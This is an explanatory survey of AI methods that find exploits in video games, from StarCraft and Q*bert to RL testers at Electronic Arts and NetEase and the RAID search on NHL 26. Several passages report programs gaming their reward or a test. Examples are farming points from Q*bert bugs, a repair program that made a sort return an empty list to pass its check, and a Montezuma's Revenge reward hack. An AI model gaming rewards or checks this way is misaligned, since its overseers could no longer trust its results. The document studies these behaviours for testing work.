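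Even in a competition, a losing program doesn't always have a flaw that is simple to fix. Churchill describes three programs that beat one another in a cycle in 2011. Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19. Each had a weakness that one of the others could exploit, and fixing it might have made the program weaker against another opponent.

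Newer training methods haven't made programs unbeatable either. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an attack program against the best player from each of several training methods for two-player games, and it eventually won more than half of its games against each one. If a search can nearly always find some way to win, a programmer learns more from how easily it won and what the opponent did wrong than from the win itself.

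### One weakness at a time

Blackadar and Denzinger admit that their search concentrates on the first weakness it detects. A winning candidate has the best chance of becoming a parent, so later generations are likely to contain more and more versions of the same attack. The search usually can't find a different weakness until someone fixes the first.

A programmer can fix the fault and run the search again, but this is slow if each search takes up to 17 hours and each repair takes days, and inconvenient for a developer who wants to see all the major problems before deciding what to change. Blackadar and Denzinger wanted a way to keep the search away from problems it had already found, which Fuchs and colleagues later attempted in NHL 26.

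They also planned to add the economic side of StarCraft. This would have been difficult because players build new units during the game, and each one needs its own action sequence. The University of Calgary's *Bibliography for our works on using AI methods*, last updated in 2017, lists no later paper on testing.

In the full game, Overmind, the program that won the 2010 tournament, would have been a good target for evolved attacks. It did not enter the next competition. Churchill reports that its team had learned that all three of the game's species could easily beat it with a rush, an early attack.

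## Q*bert: an exploit that nobody was looking for

Unlike Blackadar and Denzinger and the teams before them, who were looking for weaknesses, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter at the University of Freiburg found two exploits by accident. Their 2018 paper *Back to Basics* tested whether a very simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could play eight Atari games as well as a more elaborate one from the AI company OpenAI. In Q*bert, the simple method sometimes scored close to a million points, while OpenAI's method never averaged more than 13,000.

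Q*bert was released in arcades in 1982. The player's character hops around a pyramid of cubes, and each cube changes colour when the character lands on it. A round ends when every cube has the right colour. A snake called Coily chases the character, and the player loses a life by hopping off the edge. The Freiburg team used the 1983 version for the Atari 2600, a home console. According to Atari's Q*bert manual (1987), a player earns 25 points for each cube, 3,100 for finishing a round and 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid. The manual recommends waiting until the last moment and then jumping onto one of the flying discs at the side, so that Coily follows and falls.

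### Averaging the best 50

Chan and colleagues evolved lists of button presses. The Freiburg team evolved a policy, in the form of a neural network that looks at four recent screen images and picks a joystick movement. The network contains about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. Their method, called an evolution strategy, works like this:

1. Start with one network whose numbers are random.
2. Make 798 copies, and change every number in each copy by a small random amount.
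3. Have each copy play one game, and rank the copies by score.
4. Average the best 50 copies, with more weight for the better ones. The result is the new network.
5. Go back to step 2.

The weight of the copy ranked i is proportional to log(50.5) − log(i). The best copy contributes about 8 per cent of the average, the tenth about 3 per cent and the fiftieth almost nothing. The weight depends only on rank, so the copy that comes first has the same influence whether it scores a million points or beats the second by only ten.

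The fitness function is the game's own score. The team didn't have to design anything like the zone penalties for FIFA 99, and they had no test for unwanted behaviour because they weren't testing the game.

They trained three networks for each game and method, each for ten hours on 400 processors. Each finished network then played 30 games, which differed in how many moves the character stood idle at the start. These are the average scores in Q*bert:

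| | Simple method | OpenAI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Second network | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Third network | 5,137 | 4,300 |

None of the simple method's networks had averaged more than 8,000 at a check after two hours or less, so an experiment that ended then would have missed the huge scores.

### Luring the snake

In one of the two odd behaviours, the program collects some points and then stops advancing through the level. It waits until Coily is right beside it, then jumps off the pyramid. Coily jumps after it and dies, the program gets the points, and the cycle repeats.

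*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), whose many co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, reports that the game doesn't count the fall as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had earlier thought that the program lost a life with each jump but earned enough points for killing the snake to win it back. The manual supports the later account, since extra lives in the home version come from finishing rounds. Arcade machines did give them for points, which may explain the confusion. The program could repeat the trick until the experiment's time limit of 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes. Neither paper reports how often it did so.

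Players already knew a version of this trick. The Atari Compendium, a website that lists bugs in old Atari games, credits it to Tom E. Swingle. He jumped off the top of the pyramid to the right, whereas the program jumped off to the left. With Swingle's version, a player can pass 100,000 points without leaving the first pyramid, which takes about 200 snakes at 500 points each.

The trick is also close to what the manual recommends, which is to lure Coily over the edge by jumping onto a disc. The only fault is that falling without a disc to land on leaves the player no worse off.

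### The blinking pyramid

The other behaviour produced the huge scores. The program finishes the first level, but the game does not go on to the second. The cubes blink while the program hops around, apparently at random, and gains points very quickly. The counter on the screen resets to zero after 99,999, which happened many times in a single game. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best result at around 24,000.

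The best network triggered this bug in only 8 of its 30 games. That fits its average score, because 8 games of 960,000 points and 22 of 10,000 would average about 263,000. The other two networks scored too little to have used the bug in the same way.

The Calgary search would have rejected an exploit this unreliable, but in the Freiburg experiment each copy played only once per generation. If every copy had the same 8 in 30 chance of triggering the bug, about 213 of the 798 would do so. All of the best 50 would come from this group, so an exploit that usually fails can still dominate the search.

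### Players try it themselves

The BBC's "AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game" reported that no human player was believed to have discovered either trick. That belief was wrong about the snake and may have been wrong about the blinking pyramid. In mckafka99's forum thread *qbert infinite points* (2018), a player called FujiSkunk recalled setting off the same bug years earlier by moving the joystick during the end-of-level bonus. It never worked consistently, and FujiSkunk usually died without noticing any extra points. Memories posted after watching a video are weak evidence, but this one includes details that fit, such as Coily still being on the pyramid when the level ended.

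Other players suspected that the bug came from the emulator, the software that imitates the old console on a modern computer. But a player called gsampson35 reported triggering it on a real console and posted a video. According to the Atari Compendium, when the player copied the program's moves exactly, a red Coily appeared and the next round began as normal. To trigger the bug, the player also had to pause slightly before the first jump after finishing the level. So a person can use this exploit, but probably only after seeing it first.

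In LS650's thread *ai beats qbert in all new way* (2018), a player called ChildOfCv looked into how the game uses its memory and proposed a possible cause. The game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects in a series of memory cells, and the next cell holds the timer for the end-of-level bonus. ChildOfCv suggested that Coily sometimes moves one row too far, off the bottom of the pyramid, and the game then writes his position over the timer, so the timer never reaches zero and the level never ends. ChildOfCv had not tested this, but it would explain why the bug depends on where Coily is when the player finishes the level.

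### Whose game is it?

The BBC quotes Warren Davis, who programmed the arcade original, as saying, "This certainly doesn't look right." He doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way, and said he didn't know the home version's code.

David Hampton wrote that code. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Hampton* (2020), he recalls that Atari thought the game could not be adapted for the 2600. He had to fit it into a four-kilobyte cartridge. To save space, he left out some of the timing signals for the television picture and counted by hand how long the instructions took. One mistake would have made the picture lose synchronisation. Hampton is a better authority than Davis on how the home version was meant to work, since he had to decide how to rebuild the game for a much weaker machine.

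If the arcade game were the standard, the luring trick would be a fault, because falling costs a life in the arcade version. But so would changes that nobody objects to, such as the first-round bonus, which is 1,000 points in the arcade and 3,100 in the home version. A home version is bound to differ from the original, and many of the differences are deliberate.

The original game is a much better standard for judging an emulator, which isn't supposed to change the game at all. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a fault in the research version of another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, that stopped a player on the last life from reaching the next level. The researchers call this "clearly unintended" because it does not happen in the original game.

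It hardly matters whose intention counts in the case of the blinking pyramid, because it is hard to imagine either programmer wanting a finished level to continue forever while the score counter rolls over repeatedly.

### Half of the instructions

The manual tells players to "score as many points as possible by changing the color of every cube". The Freiburg team gave their program only the first half of that instruction. Its training made no distinction between bugs and intended play, so points from a broken level were worth as much as points from colouring cubes.

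The same method produced strategies in other games that few people would call exploits. In Breakout, the program made a hole in the wall of bricks and sent the ball through it, as good players do. In Alien, it picked up an item that makes the player invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear and killed them as they arrived. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that the program sometimes pursued large rewards like these at the expense of the game's main objective.

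Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories about evolution surprising the people who used it. In many of them, the search scored well on the measure it was given without doing what the researchers wanted. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first measured how high a creature's centre of gravity got, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that didn't move. When he instead measured how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground, some evolved a long pole with a heavy top, which toppled over and swung the bottom of the pole into the air. In another case, a program that was supposed to repair faulty sorting software made it return an empty list. The test checked only that no numbers were out of order, which is true of an empty list.

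Lehman and colleagues selected these stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so we can't tell from them how often such things happen. But the stories come from many unrelated projects, and the researchers think a poorly chosen measure is probably the most common reason evolution surprises its users.

Some of these accidents proved useful. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved a system for stopping aircraft on a carrier, which scored better the less stress it put on the plane. One solution applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero and gave the solution a perfect score. The experience led to ideas about using evolution to test software, as the Calgary group later did with FIFA 99.

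When a program trained by reward does this, AI researchers usually call it reward hacking. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, encountered it in Montezuma's Revenge. Their search program, which favours the attempts that have collected the most reward, found an undocumented bug in which a player who carries a key and jumps from a rope onto a certain platform loses the key and receives points. A new key eventually appears in the first room, so the program could collect these points forever without leaving the level. The researchers wrote a detector for the room and the jump, and made the search treat any such attempt as a death.

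They also had to guard against an older exploit, in which the player stays in a treasure room and repeatedly collects 1,000 points. When they evaluated their trained policies, they discarded any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. This test checks for unwanted behaviour, as the tests in the earlier cases do, but its purpose is to keep an exploit out of the results.

Mhammedi and Cohan allowed one other trick. Some of their best policies wait near the first room for its key to reappear, which can be faster than fetching keys from distant rooms. They call this a feature of the game, because some levels require that key more than once and a player may have to wait for it. This trick and the platform bug both depend on the same reappearing key and raise the score, so the researchers could tell them apart only by considering how the key is used in the rest of the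 game.

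## Shooter levels and online combat games: learning programs as testers

The program that broke Q*bert had no information about how people were supposed to play the game. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this is an advantage in a tester. They belonged to SEED, a research group at Electronic Arts, and developed their method with game testers. They first presented it in 2020, using small test levels for first-person shooters, in which the player sees through the character's eyes and spends much of the time navigating a map.

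Studios already tested such maps with scripted bots. A bot usually follows a navigation mesh, a simplified map of where characters can walk that developers prepare in advance. Because it takes the shortest path on the mesh, it never tests whether walls are solid. It also rarely visits the odd corners where players get stuck, since the mesh seldom covers places nobody expects players to reach. Someone may also have to rewrite the script when the level changes.

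### A reward for getting closer

SEED trained its program with reinforcement learning. The program controlled the character as a person would with a gamepad, and could make it walk, turn, sidestep and jump. It observed the character's speed and direction, the position of a goal, and what lay in 12 directions around the character. It earned a small reward for moving towards the goal and lost the same amount for moving away.

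Suppose that the reward is c points per metre and that dₜ is the distance to the goal after step t. Over n steps, the rewards add up to

c(d₀ − d₁) + c(d₁ − d₂) + … + c(dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = c(d₀ − dₙ).

Walking back and forth earns nothing, so this program can't collect points forever as the one in Q*bert did. Every route to the goal earns the same total, but a shorter route earns it sooner and leaves more time for the next goal. Training therefore favours shortcuts, including ones the designers didn't intend.

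In one level, the team had removed a wall's collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes it solid. The scripted bot walked around the wall. The learning program covered the level evenly early in training, but by the end it walked straight through the wall on a nearly perfect path to its goals.

A second level had five spots where a character gets stuck. The program received no reward for finding them but got stuck in them anyway. The team mapped where the character was whenever an attempt ran out of time, and all five spots stood out.

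The last two levels required jumping and climbing, and one of them had moving platforms. To reach 80 per cent of the maximum reward, the program needed 88 million frames in the level with the faulty wall, 299 million in the climbing level with fixed platforms and 342 million in the one with moving platforms. At the team's average speed of 30,000 actions per second, this would take between 50 minutes and a little over three hours per level. Bergdahl and colleagues would like to use such figures to estimate how hard a level is for people. This ranking of the levels looks sensible, but they didn't compare it with the time human players need.

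The study is really a demonstration. The levels were small, and the team had planted the faults and knew where to look.

### A reward for going somewhere new

A program that heads for a goal mostly tests the route to that goal. A year later, the same group removed the goals. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues rewarded their program only for visiting places it had rarely been. The map was 500 metres square and 50 metres high, with climbable walls, elevators and long series of jumps. The group ran 320 copies of the program on it at once and used their experience to train a single shared network.

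The program keeps a list of visited points, which is empty at first. If the character is more than 5 metres from every point on the list, its position becomes a new point with a visit count of 1. Otherwise, the program adds 1 to the count of the nearest point. The reward is

R = 0.5 × (1 − N/500),

where N is the visit count of that point. A new point is worth almost 0.5, the 250th visit to it is worth 0.25, and the 500th is worth nothing. With 320 copies running around, the easy places soon stop paying.

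Each attempt lasted only a minute, which was too short for a long climb from the middle of the map. The team therefore started later attempts from points that some copy had already reached, favoring those with few visits. A point with 10 visits was ten times as likely to be chosen as a point with 100.

After about 24 hours, the program had covered 90 per cent of the map. For comparison, the team ran a program that used the same starting points but pressed buttons at random. It reached only the easily accessible areas and failed the difficult jumps even with more time. This is a good comparison because the starting points alone could have explained much of the coverage. The first program had to learn to jump and climb to reach the rest.

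It also found faults that nobody had planted. In one place, the character got wedged between two objects until the physics engine threw it into the sky and out of the map. In another, the slope of two walls let it climb to a platform that players were supposed to reach only by elevator. The team closed the gap and changed the slope.

To recognise such faults, the team had designers draw a boundary around the playable area. Whenever the character crossed it at a new place, the program saved the route. Designers could also mark areas inside the map that players should never enter, and one of these turned out to be reachable. Unintended ways of playing are much harder to define than forbidden areas.

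However, a boundary could not reveal that players could climb up without the elevator, because they were allowed on the platform. The team noticed the climb when they used their software to find a route to the top and the route skipped the elevator. Recognizing that this was unintended still required a person who knew what the elevator was for.

Coverage in this study also counts only positions, so the program would earn no reward for using a weapon in a new way in a familiar place. Later work has mostly made exploration more efficient. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) reports that several cooperating programs covered more of a 3D game than one did, and in less time.

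### Wuji: winning and exploring

In an online combat game, a tester may have to win several fights before it reaches a bug, so exploring is not enough. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a testing system that tries both to make progress towards winning and to visit as many different states as possible. The team included researchers from the Chinese game company NetEase.

Wuji uses reinforcement learning to improve its policies and evolution to keep them varied. A single fitness score would require an exchange rate between the objectives (how many new states is a won fight worth?). Multi-objective evolution avoids this by comparing candidates on each objective separately. Here is an example with invented numbers:

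| Policy | Mission completed | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 200 |
| B | 60% | 800 |
| C | 50% | 700 |
| D | 10% | 900 |

B is better than C on both measures, so C can be dropped. None of the other three beats another on both, so all three are worth keeping. A can test the end of the mission, D can explore near the beginning, and B can do some of each. If only progress counted, D would be dropped first.

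To decide what Wuji should look for, the team analysed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and derived four test oracles from them. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) lists what they detect:

- **Crash:** the game stops working.
- **Stuck:** the player can no longer win or continue.
- **Logic:** the game enters a state that its rules don't allow.
- **Balance:** the game is too easy or too hard.

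The team tested Wuji on a simple maze game and two commercial combat games. In the commercial games it found three unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed. These are better evidence that Wuji works than planted bugs would be, because nobody could have tuned it to find bugs they didn't know about. But three bugs give little indication of how many it missed.

### What the testers missed

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) provide a better estimate in *GBGallery*. Several of them had worked on Wuji. They put 76 bugs that NetEase developers had already fixed back into five of the company's games, then gave each of five testing programs 12 hours per game. They repeated the experiment five times. Two of the programs, DQN and A2C, use standard forms of reinforcement learning and were rewarded for playing well.

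| Testing program | States covered | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 42.9% | 15.0% |
| A2C | 41.7% | 16.6% |
| DQN | 44.6% | 18.7% |
| A2C with a novelty reward | 51.6% | 22.6% |
| Wuji | 49.6% | 23.2% |

The two A2C rows differ only in the novelty reward, which raised the average from about 13 bugs to 17. Wuji's lead over A2C with that reward is less than half a bug, so its evolutionary part added little here beyond what a simple novelty bonus achieved. Of the 76 bugs, 36 were found by none of the five programs.

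Random actions did surprisingly well, partly because they include foolish ones. In a tower defence game, where the player builds towers to stop attackers, the screen still showed an attack value of 10 after the player had destroyed all their own towers. Only the random program found this bug, because the others lost reward for destroying a tower. But programs that had learned to play found two bugs that the random program missed, both involving skills that players can use only in the last 45 seconds of the game.

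### One strong exploit or many places

A program trained to maximize reward tends to find a powerful exploit and then stay with it. After training, SEED's first program always took the route through the missing wall. If a longer route had also had a faulty wall, the program would have gained nothing by using it until someone repaired the first one. The StarCraft search had the same problem with its first winning attack. But because SEED's program was trained to be quick, its consistent choice of that route shows that the fault is worth exploiting.

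A program that seeks novelty will probably walk through both walls, but it has no reason to do so repeatedly. The formula in Gordillo and colleagues' study gives no reward after 500 visits, whereas a sweet spot is valuable because a player can keep coming back to it. Such a program would soon have stopped getting a novelty reward for luring the snake off the pyramid in Q*bert. It also never learns to win, so testers can't use it to tell whether a shortcut decides a match or only saves a few steps.

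Results from NetEase's games suggest that combining rewards for exploration and progress helps, but the two are hard to balance. Luo and colleagues point out that a program that explores without progressing misses the later parts of a game, while rewarding progress without variation can keep reinforcing the same narrow path. Fuchs and colleagues wanted a different kind of variety for NHL 26, with different ways of playing that all score often.

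### Crashes, traps and easy wins

Better exploration makes it more important to recognize problems automatically, since nobody can watch 320 characters for a whole day. Crashes are easy to recognize. The oracle in Li and colleagues' study checks whether the game's process has ended, which requires no knowledge of the game.

A stuck character is nearly as easy to detect. Li and colleagues check whether an action finishes within a time limit. Gordillo and colleagues count how many attempts end at each point of the map and look for unusually high numbers. This revealed all the traps they had planted, plus an unplanned one. A designer might want a pit that nobody can climb out of, so someone should review the flagged locations, but there will be few of them.

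The program does not distinguish an easy win, such as an unfair goal in FIFA 99, from a fair one. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* says that rules of thumb can catch possible balance problems, and in a sense they can. Li and colleagues set limits for each case, such as the shortest feasible time for a player to finish a task or the most health a monster should have. But someone has to understand the task well enough to choose the limit.

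A time limit detects only one sign of unintended play. Suppose developers expect a fight to last three minutes and want a warning about any win in under one. The warning would miss a player who shoots for four minutes from a corner the enemy can't reach, but would flag an expert who wins fairly in 55 seconds. Raising the limit to five minutes would catch the player in the corner, but it would also flag nearly every ordinary win. A trained program may also react faster than any person, in which case its fair wins could trigger the warning repeatedly.

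Li and colleagues knew what the balance bugs were, but the best programs found only 15 per cent of them, and nine of the 15 were not found by any program. One that Wuji did find gave the player so much health that he always won. The researchers had restored that bug and written a check to match it, but an exploit that nobody has thought of would have no such check.

The language-model tester TITAN still relies on people to help identify bugs, according to *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025).

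### Testing in 2026

According to Luo and colleagues, Electronic Arts used learning programs for difficult navigation in Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space and kept scripted bots for other work. Bergdahl and colleagues had recommended this division of labour because they found training much easier on single, well-separated tasks. The learning programs still needed training, and someone had to connect them to each new version of the game.

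Other developers have been slower to adopt the idea. Politowski, Guéhéneuc and Petrillo (2022), in *Towards Automated Video Game Testing*, surveyed game developers and found them sceptical of automated testers. Research on combining exploration with bug detection has also been fairly slow. *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* (2026) still counts Wuji among the most recent systems of its kind, seven years after it appeared.

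One newer approach lets the tester observe the game's code as it runs. *CA2* (Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues, 2026), a study from McGill University and the game company Ubisoft, points out that a character can trigger different code from the same place depending on what it does next. A map of visited places would miss this. The program therefore receives a list of the functions (named pieces of code) that its last action triggered, and the name of a target function that it should get the game to run.

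They tested it on Crafter, a survival game, and on a simple robot game:

| | Crafter | Robot game |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target function, without the list | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Reached the target function, with the list | 56.5% | 47.2% |
| Functions covered, without the list | 93.0% | 72.0% |
| Functions covered, with the list | 96.9% | 79.5% |

This could help a studio test code it has just changed in an update. But the study measures whether the program reaches functions, not whether it finds bugs, and Li and colleagues give some reason for caution. Within 30 minutes, the testers in their games had covered most of the code they would ever cover. In three of the five games, the number of bugs found followed the number of states covered more closely than the amount of code covered.

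Code coverage would help even less in finding a sweet spot. A goal from the corner kick in FIFA 99 presumably runs the same scoring code as any other goal, so a tester could cover every function without trying the kick. CA2 is also unlikely to find such a trick, because it learns from 500 recordings of people playing the two games. It therefore starts with some information about how people normally play, which Bergdahl and colleagues thought a tester was better off without.

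## NHL 26: finding many different ways to beat the goalkeeper

In July 2026, Fuchs and colleagues at Electronic Arts published a method called Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), which they tested on the goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. A program that maximises reward tends to find one exploit and keep using it, while a program that only seeks novelty isn't rewarded for scoring. RAID tries to avoid both problems by training a program to score as often as it can, then starting the search again with no reward for scoring the same way.

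Blackadar and Denzinger wanted something similar for StarCraft in 2011, because their search usually couldn't find a second weakness until someone had fixed the first. The basic idea was already in *A Sequential Niche Technique for Multimodal Function Optimization* (Beasley, Bull and Martin, 1993), which describes running a genetic algorithm repeatedly and lowering the fitness of anything close to a solution already found, so each new run had to search elsewhere.

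The goalkeeper still needs retesting after the game is on sale. According to EA Sports' *NHL 26* (2025) update notes, a December 2025 update improved the goalkeeper's reactions to shots from sharp angles and to dump-ins (pucks shot deep into the opponents' end). The same update corrected a fault that had made the puck carrier's legs too strong against an opponent's stick. Such a change can affect which attacks work even though it doesn't alter the goalkeeper.

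### One attacker and one goalkeeper

RAID's program controls a single attacker, who has the puck and faces only the goalkeeper. The attacker's starting position varies, so the program has to learn how to reach a good scoring position as well as what to do there.

A program could easily use a game controller in ways that no person could. Fuchs and colleagues therefore let it make only one decision every five frames. If the game runs at 60 frames per second, that is 12 decisions per second. They also smooth the movement of the sticks, so the program can't flick one from far left to far right in an instant. Suppose, for example, that each decision moves the stick halfway from its current position to the one the program wants, and that far left is −1 and far right is +1. A program that suddenly wants to go right would move the stick from −1 to 0, then to 0.5, then to 0.75. (The halfway rule is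 invented, but any smoothing has this kind of effect.)

The program still has one big advantage over a person because it receives exact positions and speeds, which a player has to judge by eye. But these limits address a weakness of the FIFA 99 kick-off study, whose attacks depended on timing that people would have found hard to match.

The program receives a reward for scoring goals and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and taking promising shots. These smaller rewards could influence which exploits it finds. For example, a program rewarded for every metre it gains may take longer to find a long-range shot that the goalkeeper cannot stop.

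The researchers measure success by the goal rate, the share of attempts that end in a goal. RAID counts what a program does as a strategy if its goal rate is at least 10 per cent. The Calgary group's rule for FIFA 99 was much stricter, requiring at least 80 goals in 100 runs. RAID's lower threshold includes more ordinary shots, but also weaknesses that could help a player without producing a goal every time.

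### Twenty runs and two kinds of shot

The simplest way to look for several exploits is to train several programs independently and hope they learn different things. Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 programs this way, using ordinary reinforcement learning. Nine ended up with one kind of shot and 11 with another.

Once a program in training scores regularly, switching to a new kind of shot lowers its reward at first, even if that shot would eventually work just as well. Each program therefore tends to settle on the first good shot it learns, and two kinds of shot were evidently much easier to learn than the rest.

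More runs would have helped, but slowly. Suppose that a third kind of shot comes first in one run out of 20 on average. The chance that 20 runs all miss it is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A tester would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If each run took as long as one of RAID's early rounds (about an hour and 24 minutes), this would take about 83 hours, nearly all of them spent learning the same two shots.

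Training a group of programs together doesn't necessarily solve this either. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* that such groups often learn strategies that look identical, unless the group is too large to train practically.

### Taking away the reward for old shots

RAID trains its programs one after another:

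1. Train a program to score, using the rewards described above.
2. Stop when training has converged (the program has settled on a way of playing) or when one of several early stopping rules applies.
3. If the program has not reached a goal rate of 10 per cent, discard it and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, record 100 of its goals. Note the most common type of shot and the average position from which the program took them.
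5. Add this description to a list of known strategies. From now on, give no reward for a shot of the same type within 2 metres of that position.
6. Go back to step 1.

An example with invented coordinates shows how the list works. Let the first number be the distance in metres out from the goal line, and the second the distance to the left or right of the middle of the net, with right positive. The first program scores mostly with wrist shots, in which the player sweeps the puck forward with the front of the blade. Its average position is (6, 3). During the second round, a new program tries these four shots, and all of them go in:

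| Shot | Distance from (6, 3) | Reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist shot from (7, 4) | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 m | No |
| Wrist shot from (8, 4) | √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 m | Yes |
| Wrist shot from (6, −3) | 6 m | Yes |
| Backhand from (6, 3) | 0 m | Yes |

The backhand, which uses the other side of the blade, earns a reward even from exactly the same place. If the second program settles on backhands from around (5, −2), RAID adds that to the list. A third program then has to avoid wrist shots near (6, 3) and backhands near (5, −2), but it can use any other type of shot from either place.

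The third row is a mirror image of the original position. RAID's rule treats it as different, which is reasonable in hockey because a player holds the stick on one side of the body, so shooting from the left is not just the reverse of shooting from the right.

Each entry on the list rules out one type of shot from a small part of the ice. A circle with a radius of 2 metres covers about 12.6 square metres, or roughly 2.5 per cent of the ice between the goal line and the blue line of an NHL rink. So after many rounds, a program still has plenty of places to shoot from. But it will fail if few of them offer a good chance of scoring, or if training doesn't find the ones that do.

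### Fewer successes in later rounds

Ten rounds took 14 hours on one PC, and 30 rounds took 48 hours. In the search that ran for 30 rounds, the successes became steadily rarer:

| Rounds | Programs that reached a 10% goal rate |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 6 |
| 21–30 | 3 |

If the first ten rounds of this search also took about 14 hours, they produced a strategy every 1.4 hours. The remaining 34 hours produced nine more, or one every 3.8 hours. Fuchs and colleagues stopped the search by hand because they thought it was unlikely to find much more of interest in a practical amount of time.

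A failed round doesn't mean there are no strategies left to find, though. RAID adds nothing to its list after a failure, so the next program trains under the same rules, and its result can differ only by chance. Round 11 failed, but round 12 succeeded. Rounds 23, 24 and 25 failed before round 26 found a strategy, and rounds 27, 28 and 29 failed before round 30 found another. A studio that had set RAID to stop after three failures in a row would have missed both.

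The best time to stop also depends on what the tester counts as a different strategy. The programs from rounds 12 and 13 shot from similar positions, but one used a backhand and the other a snap shot (a quick flick with little backswing), and they skated very different paths to get there. If the rule had considered position alone, RAID would probably have withheld the reward for the program from round 13. The researchers expect that RAID would find fewer strategies under such a rule, so the best time to stop would come earlier.

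### Six exploits that testers had already found

A hockey expert at the company reviewed the strategies. Six of them, all from one experiment, were similar to exploits that human testers had found in manual sessions lasting hours.

The overlap between RAID's exploits and the testers' is good evidence that RAID finds real weaknesses, because the testers found theirs by playing, without the program's help, and the program had no description of them. It also suggests that people can use these exploits, since people already had. In FIFA 99, only the simplest attacks had comparable support.

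It is harder to say how thorough the search is, because six matches mean little without the number of exploits the testers knew about. RAID did very well if they knew seven, but missed most of them if they knew 30. Studies that put known bugs into a game don't have this problem. Luo and colleagues describe one that used 45 bugs in three simple games, in addition to their study with NetEase's games.

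The six matches also can't show that RAID finds exploits people would miss. Its more modest advantage is that it runs without supervision. Two days of computing may take longer than a session with human testers, but the testers don't have to take the shots themselves and can use the time they save to review the results.

Outsiders can't check the exploits. Fuchs and colleagues published videos of some strategies, but didn't identify which ones the expert considered exploits. They also used an outdated version of the game, so a shot copied from the videos might no longer work. Electronic Arts has an obvious reason for this secrecy, as it did in the FIFA 99 work, but readers must again rely on the company's own judgement of what its tool found.

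### Goals without a shot

Some of the programs scored without shooting. A hockey player can do this, for example, by carrying the puck over the line or letting it bounce in off someone.

The researchers hadn't expected goals without a shot, and RAID failed to record them. It originally recorded a strategy only when the attacker shot the puck, so these goals had no shot type or shooting position to add to the list. The next program could then score in the same way and still receive the full reward. The published results put goals without a shot in a separate category.

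The researchers made this mistake even though they knew ice hockey well. Their description was a natural choice, since almost anyone listing the ways to score in hockey would begin with the type of shot and where it came from. Fuchs and colleagues see the mistake as further evidence that exploits are hard to define before someone has seen them.

The FIFA 99 search found a similarly unexpected way to win penalties from corners, but the team had already included penalties in its test, so the program could report them. In NHL 26, the program received its reward for the unexpected goals as usual, but the part of RAID that was supposed to recognise them the next time failed.

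### When an average hides two habits

RAID describes 100 goals with one position and one type of shot, which works well if the program always does roughly the same thing. But in a second search, the program from round 8 shot from one of two places, depending on where the attacker started, and about a third of its goals came from more than 2 metres from the average position. Later programs could therefore still earn a reward for those shots.

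Fuchs and colleagues point out that this could be much worse. If a program takes half its shots from (6, 4) and half from (6, −4), the average is (6, 0), 4 metres from both. RAID would withhold the reward for shots from the middle, where this program never shoots, so the next program could learn to shoot from the same two spots.

This would waste a round and could also hide a weakness in the goalkeeper. If the goalkeeper were weak against the same type of shot from (6, 0), no later program would have a reason to try that shot. A tester reading the list would also be misled, because it would include a shot from the middle that nobody had taken.

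The same problem affects the type of shot. A program that scores 55 times with a wrist shot and 45 times with a backhand is listed as a wrist shot, so the backhand remains available. Some programs do switch between two types.

They suggest grouping the goals before describing them. The standard k-means method divides points into a chosen number of clusters, each around its own average. With two clusters, the example above would produce the positions (6, 4) and (6, −4), and RAID could then exclude both. However, someone has to choose the number of clusters. Too few would still average separate habits together, and too many would fill the list with small variations on the same shot.

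Even a perfect description of the shot would leave out what happened before it. Suppose one attacker skates straight to (6, 3) and shoots, while another first lures the goalkeeper to the wrong side and shoots from the same place. Only the second is likely to involve a fault in the goalkeeper's behaviour, but RAID would treat them as the same strategy. If a program learned the simple version first, later programs would have no reason to learn the one that lures the goalkeeper.

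### Different ways to measure difference

A method that compares everything a program does could avoid this. Zhou and colleagues also train programs one after another, but they compare the actions themselves. For every new attempt, they calculate how likely an earlier program would have been to take the same actions in the same states:

D = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the earlier program chooses action aₜ in state sₜ. An attempt counts as new if D is above a chosen threshold for every earlier program. If it is too similar, the new program ignores the game's own reward for that attempt and earns a reward for being different instead.

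Suppose an attempt has three actions, which the earlier program would have chosen with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Then D = −log(0.648) ≈ 0.4. If the probabilities were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, D would be about 5.1. With a threshold of 2, only the second attempt would count as new.

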